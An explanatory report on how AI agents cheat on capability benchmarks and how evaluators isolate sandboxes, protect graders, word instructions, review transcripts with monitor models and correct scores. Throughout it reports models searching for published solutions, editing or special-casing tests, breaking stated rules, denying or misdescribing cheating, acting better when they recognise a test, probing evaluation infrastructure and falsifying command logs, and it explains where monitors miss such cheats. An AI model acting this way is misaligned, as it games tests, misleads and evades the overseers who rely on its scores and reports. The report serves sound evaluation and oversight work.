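Coding tests rarely need the open web, so evaluators can run many of them offline. CAISI used to run SWE-bench Verified with internet access, mainly so that agents could install software. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow access, so CAISI had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they ran the test offline. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. Its hacking tests allow agents to install packages and visit approved sites.

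Agents can still find answers on approved sites. A package registry (a site that distributes software libraries) offers the current version of a library, which may contain the fix that the agent is supposed to write. o3 got a fix this way. Cursor's stricter setup blocks everything except package registries, so agents may still be able to get some fixes from them. Evaluators could prevent this by preparing the necessary packages in advance or by offering a copy of the registry frozen at the date of the bug.

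All of this assumes that the block holds, which it failed to do in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

The simplest protection is to grade the work in an environment the agent has never had access to. For SWE-bench tasks, Gupta and colleagues copied only the agent's changes into a separate container and ran the tests there. But Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, such as building software or setting up a system, have to be graded on the machine the agent used, because the result is the state of that machine.

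SWE-bench also restores the original test files before grading, so that an agent's changes to them don't affect its score. In CAISI's logs, all five models that it checked had edited test files on at least one task, for instance to skip a failing test, and none of them gained anything by it.

Even a well-protected grader can have bad tests. On 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed without fixing the bug, by removing existing checks from the program or adding special code for the cases being tested. CAISI suggests adding tests that the agent can't see, which would catch some solutions of this kind.

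In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley demonstrated an agent built to exploit the scoring of eight leading agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that, without solving a single task, the agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general-purpose assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of computer use).

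Berkeley's agent beat SWE-bench Verified, among other benchmarks, even though SWE-bench Verified restores its test files. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Every Model Cheats* that the agent could interfere with the program that runs the tests and make every test appear to pass. They also cite a second audit, BenchJack, which found that most of ten prominent benchmarks allowed near-perfect scores without any real work, and sorted the design flaws into eight recurring patterns.

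These results show how far software built for the purpose could inflate a score, but not that ordinary models inflate their scores this much. A 100% from an agent that solves nothing would be easy to spot, but a model that used the same flaw on one task in twenty would be much harder to notice.

Fixing such flaws seems to help a lot. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment with 13 models and no internet access in which hardening the environment reduced the rate of exploits by 87.7%.

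### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions are much cheaper than any of these controls. In July 2026, the security company Dreadnode published the largest test of how well they work on hacking tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models from seven developers the 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench. Each agent had web search and up to 30 minutes per challenge. The models attempted every challenge under three conditions:

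- With no instruction about cheating.
- With a standard instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution online or reading the flag from the test's own files.
- With a severe instruction, which listed the prohibited actions, said that the test was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

The runs produced 1,518 transcripts, which the researchers audited with a language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers. They excluded one model's 23 runs under the standard instruction because in most of them the model stopped without doing anything.

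| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Challenges solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempts with cheating by web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts with cheating through the test's own files or systems | 15 | 29 | 20 |

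Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an old DeepSeek model, didn't pass any challenges in that condition.

"Cheating" is a slightly harsh word for the first column, since nobody had told these agents that they couldn't look things up. The study also counts a pass as cheated if the agent searched for a published solution, whether or not it needed one, which makes some of the headline figures misleading. Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes without an instruction were clean. But GPT-5.4 solved 9 challenges cleanly under the standard instruction, so it could evidently do most of them by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 had 19 passes without an instruction, 11 of them cheated, and 20 clean passes under the standard instruction.

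A better estimate of the inflation is 5 to 7 points on average, rather than the 15 points the study reports. It comes from comparing the overall pass rate without an instruction (41.5%) with the clean rates under the two instructions (36.0% and 34.4%). This estimate is still rough because each model tried each challenge only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's total can change by about 4 challenges out of 23 by chance.

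The instructions clearly reduced cheating, with no sign that they made the models worse at the challenges. Kouremetis and colleagues note a similar result on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly, where stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

An instruction is still weaker than blocking the means of cheating because, as Angulo and colleagues note, it depends on the model's obedience. Even under the severe instruction, eight models passed tasks by cheating. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Evaluators therefore still have to check the transcripts, and their results depend on how much cheating they catch. Blocking access to the published solutions would have prevented the 25 remaining cases of cheating by web search.

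Models also respond differently to the instructions. Opus 4.8 went from cheating on 65% of challenges to cheating on none under the severe instruction, while Qwen3-Coder Next stayed at 17% in all three conditions. If an evaluator relies on the instruction alone, a comparison of these two models partly measures their obedience. Cutting off the network, by contrast, affects every model in the same way.

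Cheating through the test's own files and systems didn't fall when cheating by web search did. Seven models tried it under the severe instruction but not when there was no such instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions redirected some of the cheating, but the numbers are small, so this is only weak evidence.

Instructions have one advantage over removing files, which is that they can cover files the evaluator doesn't know about. For example, "Don't read the flag from the test's files" applies even to a file left there by mistake. Clearer wording can also help the people and programs that review transcripts. CAISI's original prompt for CVE-Bench forbade agents from looking up any further details about the vulnerability. The revised prompt allowed them to download the target's source code, as human researchers do, but forbade looking up analyses of the vulnerability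 or code that exploits it. After the change, CAISI's automated reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

### What isolation costs in realism

Programmers and hackers routinely use the web, so an offline test can underestimate what a model could do in practice. In CAISI's logs, agents mostly used the internet to install packages. On hacking challenges, they also read documentation and looked up the factors of large numbers in a public database. Terminal-Bench 2 can't run offline because its tasks need the internet.

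Turning off web search lowered Tongyi DeepResearch's score from 87% to 72% on MedMCQA, a medical test, and from 41% to 28% on MedXpertQA, a harder one. With search on, the model had come across leaked answers to only about 1% of the MedXpertQA questions, so almost all of the drop on that test must have come from losing legitimate help. Turning off search therefore distorted the MedXpertQA score much more than the leaks had, unless the aim was to measure what the model knows without looking anything up.

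Removing a project's history has a similar drawback, because programmers read old commits to learn why the code looks the way it does. Gupta and colleagues removed only the later commits, so their agents could still do this, but Jain removed the entire history while the agent was working. Some of the drop Jain measured may therefore come from losing legitimate information, including documentation on the web.

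*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) goes further by blocking web access, though it acknowledges that some bug reports link to pages or images that the agent then can't open. It also prohibits two common commands for viewing a project's history. If an agent can't be prevented from using them, any successful run that contains one counts as a failure, even if the agent only looked at old commits. This rule is easy to enforce, but it penalises normal programming.

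How much realism to give up depends on what the score is for. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help somebody break into a hospital's computers. The attacker would have the web, so an offline test could make the model look safer than it is. But if the test uses old challenges with published solutions, a model with web access could look up the answers and seem more dangerous than it is. Running the test with and without web access gives a range, although the real answer could lie outside it if the challenges are unlike real attacks.

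New tasks avoid most of this dilemma. If nobody has published a solution, an agent can search the web as freely as a person would and still have to do the work. For this reason, Jain prefers tests built from private code, and Kouremetis and colleagues cite a similar argument for using live, unreleased hacking challenges. The evaluator still has to keep the answers out of the sandbox and protect the grader.

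## How much cheating does transcript review catch?

Evaluators can rarely block every way to cheat in advance, so they also check transcripts afterwards. In the most direct test of this method, language models reviewing transcripts caught nearly nine in ten cheats on short programming problems, but only about half on repairs to large programs. Reviewers also flag some honest runs, which matters most when cheating is rare.

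### How a review works

A large evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, too many for people to read, and CAISI warns that spot checks can miss infrequent behaviour. If one run in 300 involves cheating, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has about a 72% chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI and UK AISI therefore use both human checks and a language model that reads every transcript.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes one such system:

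1. Evaluators write a rubric for each benchmark. It lists the known shortcuts, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and has an "other" category for anything they didn't foresee.
2. A reviewer model receives the rubric, the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a bug.
3. For each kind of cheating it finds, the reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It adds a separate flag if the cheating led directly to a pass.
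4. Three different models review each transcript, and the system combines their scores. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.
5. People check each case of successful cheating before CAISI reports it.

The human check covers only what the reviewer models flagged, so it removes false alarms but can't find cheating the models missed. To estimate how much they miss, evaluators need transcripts in which they already know a model cheated. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators that recommends building a reviewer by repeatedly testing and revising it. UK AISI and Meridian Labs have released Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work.

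Evaluators can also ask one model the same question several times and take the majority answer. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a detector of this kind, which its developers tuned by checking hundreds of its detections by hand. The detector classed 30% of the models' solutions on GSO, a test of making software run faster, as cheating. GSO's correctness tests rejected many of those, but 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed.

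### What CAISI's reviewers found

CAISI applied its system to old logs from three benchmarks. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and not every model took every test.

| Benchmark | Cheating that worked | Cheating that never worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online: GPT-5 three times, o3 once | Guessing the flag: all 14 models |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Reading newer code: o3 twice. Passing the tests without a real fix: o4-mini five times | Editing the tests: all five models |
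| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Causing the required effect without the intended vulnerability: five models | Editing a local copy of the target's code: at least seven models |

On SWE-bench Verified, the five models made one attempt at each task, so the seven successful cheats were 0.3% of about 2,490 runs. CAISI also found that Claude Opus 4 looked at some later commits in the projects' histories, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on.

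Cheating was more concentrated on CVE-Bench, where several models found the same loopholes. One task involved a vulnerability that lets a specially written request trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o ignored the vulnerability and sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this.

Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. Some models guessed at the flag in most of their Cybench runs, and no guess was ever right. Failed cheating doesn't inflate a score, so an evaluator who wants to correct a score needs to know how often cheating succeeded. But the failures show which shortcuts models look for, and one of those shortcuts may work on the next benchmark.

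Other audits of Cybench have reported much higher rates of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues contrast CAISI's 0.3% of logs with 3.4% of successful transcripts in the 2026 Meerkat study, which implicated four models, and with 37.1% of passes in their own audit. Their audit used different models and a subset of the tasks. They call their result the "ground truth", but the three figures measure different things. CAISI's denominator includes failed runs, and its count covers only challenges that a model solved by cheating, whereas the 37.1% also includes passes where the model cheated but the solution didn't depend on it. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how many cheats CAISI's reviewers missed.

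### UK AISI's study of hacking tests

In July 2026, UK AISI published a study of how five models behaved on its own hacking tests when nobody prompted them to cheat. Each task limits which systems the agent may attack. UK AISI counted a run as cheating if the agent went outside that scope or did something the rules prohibited, even if the attempt failed.

The monitor was a language model that read each agent's reasoning and actions, and labelled both individual actions and whole runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

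| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. UK AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that the details of training matter more.

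Agents searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target (including the one they were running on), and probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer. Some tried several methods in one run. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the web, while the Anthropic models more often got around the sandbox's restrictions.

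One case came to light through a security alert rather than transcript review. UK AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying to cheat, and eventually set off the alert by writing and running code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but UK AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Because transcript review happens after a run, it would have come too late to stop the attempt.

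UK AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. That holds only if the monitor's misses outnumber its mistaken flags. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce mistaken flags, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheats that people had found by hand. This check is sensible, but it probably somewhat overstates the share of cheats the monitor catches, because the test set leaves out cheats that are hard for people to notice.

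UK AISI also has people review the transcripts for its published capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in those results without being caught.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

UK AISI tried asking models whether they had cheated, which takes much less work than reviewing transcripts, but the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which may sometimes have been an honest misunderstanding.

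Models sometimes disclose cheating without being asked. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted the solutions to programming tasks where agents could find them. Claude Opus 5 ended one run by reporting that it had read a test file containing the full solution, and offered to redo the task without it. An admission like this is good evidence and takes almost no effort to collect, but a denial is much weaker evidence because models in UK AISI's tests often failed to acknowledge cheating that the monitor had found.

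Reading the model's written reasoning has similar limits. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cases, because it decides for each step how much to write. This leaves the reviewer with only the action to judge, though it isn't evidence of concealment. UK AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this part of the study.

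A model that discusses the rules may still break them. GPT-5.6 Sol once considered whether using a particular interface would be a violation, then took a different prohibited action instead. In Roth and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of a folder. It ran the solution program stored there and suggested in its reasoning that running a file might not count as reading it. That reasoning helps the reviewer see what happened, but in other cases a model's reasoning can mislead by giving an innocent explanation that the reviewer may accept.

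Transcript review also depends on the transcript being accurate. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, some agents developed ways to make the record of their commands show actions they hadn't taken, according to an independent investigation described in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026).

### Tests in which the evaluator knows who cheated

To measure what reviewers miss, evaluators need a large set of cheats that they can identify without a reviewer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) produces such a set by making programming tasks impossible. It keeps the written description of a task but changes the tests to contradict it. For example, if the correct answer to a counting problem is 2, the altered test expects 3. Another version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the agent to follow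 the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the two conflict. An agent that passes the tests must therefore have broken these rules.

A language model wrote the alterations, and some failed to make the task impossible. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the official fix and on the unchanged program, and discarded it if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed answer and 3.4% of those with a contradiction. They couldn't do the same for the tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions, so a few of the passes counted as cheating there may be honest solutions.

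Models cheated often on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with a contradiction. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how many times the test had called it and gave a different answer each time. In one case GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that it would match two different expected values.

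Zhong and colleagues then gave the passing transcripts to two reviewer models. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short and self-contained, the reviewers caught 86–89% of the cheats. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

One of the missed cheats shows why long tasks are harder to review. The task was to stop a program from using outdated names for two database settings. The altered test required the program to prefer an outdated name over its replacement when both were present, and the agent wrote code that did so, saying this preserved "backward compatibility". The reviewer accepted this common and legitimate reason for keeping old behaviour, although the change contradicted the purpose of the repair. A reviewer who could compare the code with the official fix, as CAISI's reviewers can, might have noticed.

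The same reviewers read 2,850 passing transcripts from the ordinary versions of the tasks, to see how often they would flag honest work. The share they flagged is only an upper limit on the false alarm rate, because most of the flagged transcripts that Zhong and colleagues checked by hand showed real cheating.

These detection rates are the best evidence on what reviewers miss, but they cover only one kind of grader gaming and reviewer models from 2025. Fetching a published solution from the web leaves a more obvious trace than a badly justified line of code, so reviewers probably catch it more often. Newer reviewers should do better, although newer agents may be better at producing plausible explanations. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language-model judge was "highly effective" in unambiguous cases on problems from LiveCodeBench, which fits the result for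 short tasks.

Roth and colleagues don't need a reviewer. They took the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench and added a folder called "admin" containing the solution and the tests. Software in the sandbox logs every time the agent opens one of those files, however persuasively the agent explains its actions.

Without any instruction about cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of the tasks. With a vague warning to avoid unintended solutions, it did so in 15.9%, and with an instruction not to access solutions or tests, in none. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the vague warning coincided with an increase, from 47.7% to 59.8%, and even an explicit order not to read the folder left the rate at 16.3%. (A note in the folder said what the files were for, but didn't forbid reading them.)

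The log covers only the planted files, so it misses any other kind of cheating, and these rates are lower bounds too. It also records only that an agent opened a file, so a reviewer still has to work out from the transcript what the agent did with the contents.

### What a reviewer's errors do to the count

Suppose that a reviewer catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, and that an evaluation has 500 runs. The results depend heavily on how common cheating is:

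| | 10% of runs involve cheating | 1% of runs involve cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 50 | 5 |
| Cheats caught | 40 | 4 |
| Cheats missed | 10 | 1 |
| Honest runs wrongly flagged | 9 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | about 71% |
| Share of all runs flagged | 9.8% | 2.8% |

When the real rate of cheating is 10%, the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the share of runs flagged is almost exactly right even though the reviewer misjudges 19 runs. When the real rate is 1%, most of the flags are false, and the share flagged is almost three times the real rate. An unchecked count can therefore be too high or too low. If people check the flags and remove all the false ones, the measured rates become 8% and 0.8%, which are lower bounds on the real rates.

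Evaluators who know the reviewer's error rates can calculate the real rate of cheating without checking every flag. If the reviewer flags a share *q* of all runs, catches a share *s* of cheats and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest runs, the real rate is (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). In the first column, this gives (0.098 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 10%.

The correction is sensitive to small errors when cheating is rare. In the second column it gives 1%, but it would give slightly less than zero if the evaluator took the false-alarm rate to be 3% instead of 2%. The correction also depends on measuring *s* on the kind of cheating that the test would involve. If a reviewer catches 88% of cheats on short tasks but only 50% on long ones, an evaluator who used 88% for a test of long tasks would considerably underestimate the cheating.

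Using several reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. Three independent reviewers with these error rates, deciding by majority, would catch about 90% of cheats and wrongly flag only about 0.1% of honest runs. But if all three accept the same plausible excuse, the majority will do no better than a single reviewer. The real benefit is somewhere in between, and evaluators can measure it only on transcripts whose true labels they know.

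### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news stories reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The stories relied on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%.

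*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but not wide enough to explain differences this large. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

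The benchmark covers more than cheating on capability tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model could be careful in such situations and still look up the answer to a hacking challenge.

Cheating rates on one kind of test don't predict rates on another well. Roth and colleagues ran four models on their own benchmark and two older ones. The models cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted-file test and least often on ImpossibleBench.

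A model might also behave better because it recognises the test. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a test environment with a planted shortcut, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). These findings, which the post calls very tentative, come from a couple of days' work on one environment, but they suggest that a low cheating rate on an obvious test of honesty may not hold elsewhere.

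Peralice also nearly cleared Fable 5.2 of cheating it had committed. The model's cheating rate was near zero in most of the environments, and its explanations in the flagged runs sounded so honest that the automatic grader seemed to be wrong. On closer inspection, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. A human check can therefore remove true flags as well as false ones if the reviewer relies on the model's own account.

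The fall in detected cheating is probably partly real, since the differences on Gray Swan's benchmark are so large. If a model refrains from cheating because it recognises a capability test, its score is still a sound measure of capability, but the evaluator has learned little about how it behaves in real use. If the model cheats in ways that reviewers no longer notice, the score is wrong. Evaluators can check for this without relying on reviewers by running the same tasks with a known shortcut open and then closed, as Gupta and colleagues did with the later commits in SWE-Bench Pro. If the score drops when the shortcut is closed but reviewers found no cheating, they probably missed some.

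## What is a score worth once cheating has been found?

An evaluator who finds that a model cheated on a task still doesn't know whether it could have done the task honestly. They can count the run as a failure, count it as a success, drop it, or repair the task and run it again. When cheating is common, this choice can greatly change the result. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours under one rule and more than 270 hours under another.

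### Three scores from the same runs

Suppose a model makes 200 runs, and reviewers find 100 honest passes, 60 honest failures and 40 passes that the model got by cheating.

| Treatment of the 40 cheats | Score | Honest passes this assumes among the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 100/200 = 50% | 0 |
| Count as successes | 140/200 = 70% | 40 |
| Drop | 100/160 = 62.5% | 25 |

If the model could have passed *h* of the 40 honestly, its honest score is (100 + *h*)/200. Since *h* can be anything from 0 to 40, the honest score lies between 50% and 70%. Increasing the number of runs to 2,000 in the same proportions would reduce the standard error of the 50% figure from about 3.5 points to 1.1, but it wouldn't narrow that range.

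The lower bound holds only if the reviewers found every cheat. If they missed 10 cheats among the 100 "honest" passes, the honest score could be as low as 45%. Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in Gupta and colleagues' tests on SWE-Bench Pro. If passes where the model opened the official fix are counted as failures, its score is 52.8%, but it scored only 50.6% once the later commits were removed. The 2-point gap could be chance, or the model could have learned from the commit history in ways the count missed.

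Missed cheats don't threaten the upper bound, because they already count as passes. (It can still be slightly too low if an agent wasted its time on a failed cheat and would otherwise have solved the task.)

A buyer who wants software that works within the rules can reasonably use the 50% score, while a government worried about dangerous abilities should give more weight to the 70% score. Counting cheats as failures also mixes ability with obedience, so two equally able models can get different scores if one follows the rules more often.

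CAISI suggests discarding runs that involve cheating when they are rare, and having a language model automatically mark them as failures when they are common. Discarding is harmless if only 2 of 200 runs involve cheating, because those runs can change the score by at most one percentage point, however they are counted. Automatic marking is practical at scale, but it also fails honest runs that the model wrongly flags as cheating.

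### When dropping runs gives the wrong answer

Dropping cheated runs assumes that the model would have passed them at the same rate as the others. If it cheats mostly on hard tasks, the remaining runs overstate its ability. In its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found that agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. METR also found cheating in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks.

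Suppose that the 200 runs were split evenly between easy and hard tasks:

| | Honest passes | Honest failures | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Hard tasks | 15 | 45 | 40 |

On hard tasks, the model passed 15 of its 60 honest runs, or 25%. At that rate, it would have passed 10 of the 40 cheated runs without cheating, for a true score of 55%. Dropping the cheated runs gives 62.5%, because the remaining test is easier, with 100 easy runs and only 60 hard ones.

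The evaluator can correct for this by scoring easy and hard tasks separately and averaging the results, which gives 55%. But 55% is still too high if the model tends to cheat when it gets stuck, and the evaluator can't make the correction for a task where the model cheated on every run.

Dropping the runs that cheated works better when cheating has little to do with difficulty. Jain's results for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro allow a rough check. The model scored 87.1%, and 55 points of that came from retrieved fixes. Counting those runs as failures would give 32%, and dropping them would give about 71%. With the shortcuts blocked, the model scored 73.0%, so dropping the runs was nearly right, while counting them as failures was about 41 points too low. Dropping may have worked well here because the model looked up fixes on easy and hard tasks alike.

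### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the organization's main measure, the 50% time horizon, as the length of task that an agent should complete in half of its attempts. Length means how long a human expert would take, not how long the agent works. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results.

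The curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon (the task time at which *p* is 50%), and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)^*β*, so they shrink by the same factor each time tasks become ten times longer.

This makes the horizon very sensitive to results on long tasks. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and 50% of ten-hour tasks (even odds), so its horizon is 10 hours. If counting cheats as passes raises the ten-hour figure to 67% (2 to 1), the odds only halve with each tenfold increase in length, and they don't become even until 100 hours. An extra 17 points on ten-hour tasks has multiplied the horizon by ten, even though the model attempted no 100-hour tasks.

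METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of 228 tasks it used for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 31 of those tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The shape of the curve is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for them than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially as evaluators add longer tasks.

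### GPT-5.6 Sol's three results

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning and to versions with and without some of its safeguards. It counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

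METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model run in the same basic harness. It notes that the rate can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks as well as the model.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
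| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The 71-hour estimate drops the cheated runs, which left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the result. The top of its interval is 11,400 hours, about five and a half years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The 11.3-hour estimate is the most useful of the three, as a rough lower estimate, though its interval reaches down to 5 hours.

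Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That ranking depends on counting cheats as failures, which penalizes the model that cheats most. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have done even a few of the long tasks without cheating, it might well be ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR used other evidence to judge what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Based on benchmark scores OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

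This evidence seems good enough for such a coarse question, despite some weaknesses. METR doesn't say how the other benchmarks treated cheating, and a trend can't rule out an unusually large jump. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information.

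The choice of rule had mattered less for an earlier OpenAI model. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, reports that METR's preliminary horizon for GPT-5.4 was 5.7 hours with cheats counted as failures and 13 hours with cheats allowed. The second figure is 2.3 times the first, compared with about 24 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. More cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol probably explains part of the difference. Its horizon was also well beyond the length of the longest tasks, where small changes in the results have huge effects on the estimate.

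### Repairing the task and running it again

Evaluators can rerun the questions a model cheated on instead of assuming how it would have done without cheating. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran 11 flagged BrowseComp questions, Claude Opus 4.6 still got 8 right, so counting all 11 as failures would have made its score too low.

A rerun restores the score only if the repair closes the shortcut without making the honest work easier or harder, and the model doesn't find another shortcut. Deleting a stray answer file usually meets these conditions, but cutting off web access often doesn't, because the agent may also lose legitimate help. Rerunning an unrepaired task until the model doesn't cheat keeps only the runs in which it saw no need to cheat or didn't notice the shortcut, so it creates the same bias as dropping the runs with cheating.

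Repairing a test also makes new scores incomparable with older ones unless the evaluator reruns the other models. In January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks from its collection, revised 53 and added 73. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy shortcuts. Twenty-six of the revised tasks needed a new estimate of how long they take people.

METR then produced new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some were too weak to affect the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. These changes were mainly due to the different mix of tasks and to chance. Horizons from the new and old task collections therefore aren't directly comparable, and the differences between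 them don't measure the effect of the repairs alone.

A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because several people check the runs flagged for cheating. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access. An evaluator who found a serious loophole near the end of such a period would have little chance to fix the task and start again.

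### Harder tasks for newer models

By then METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. In June, it had tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

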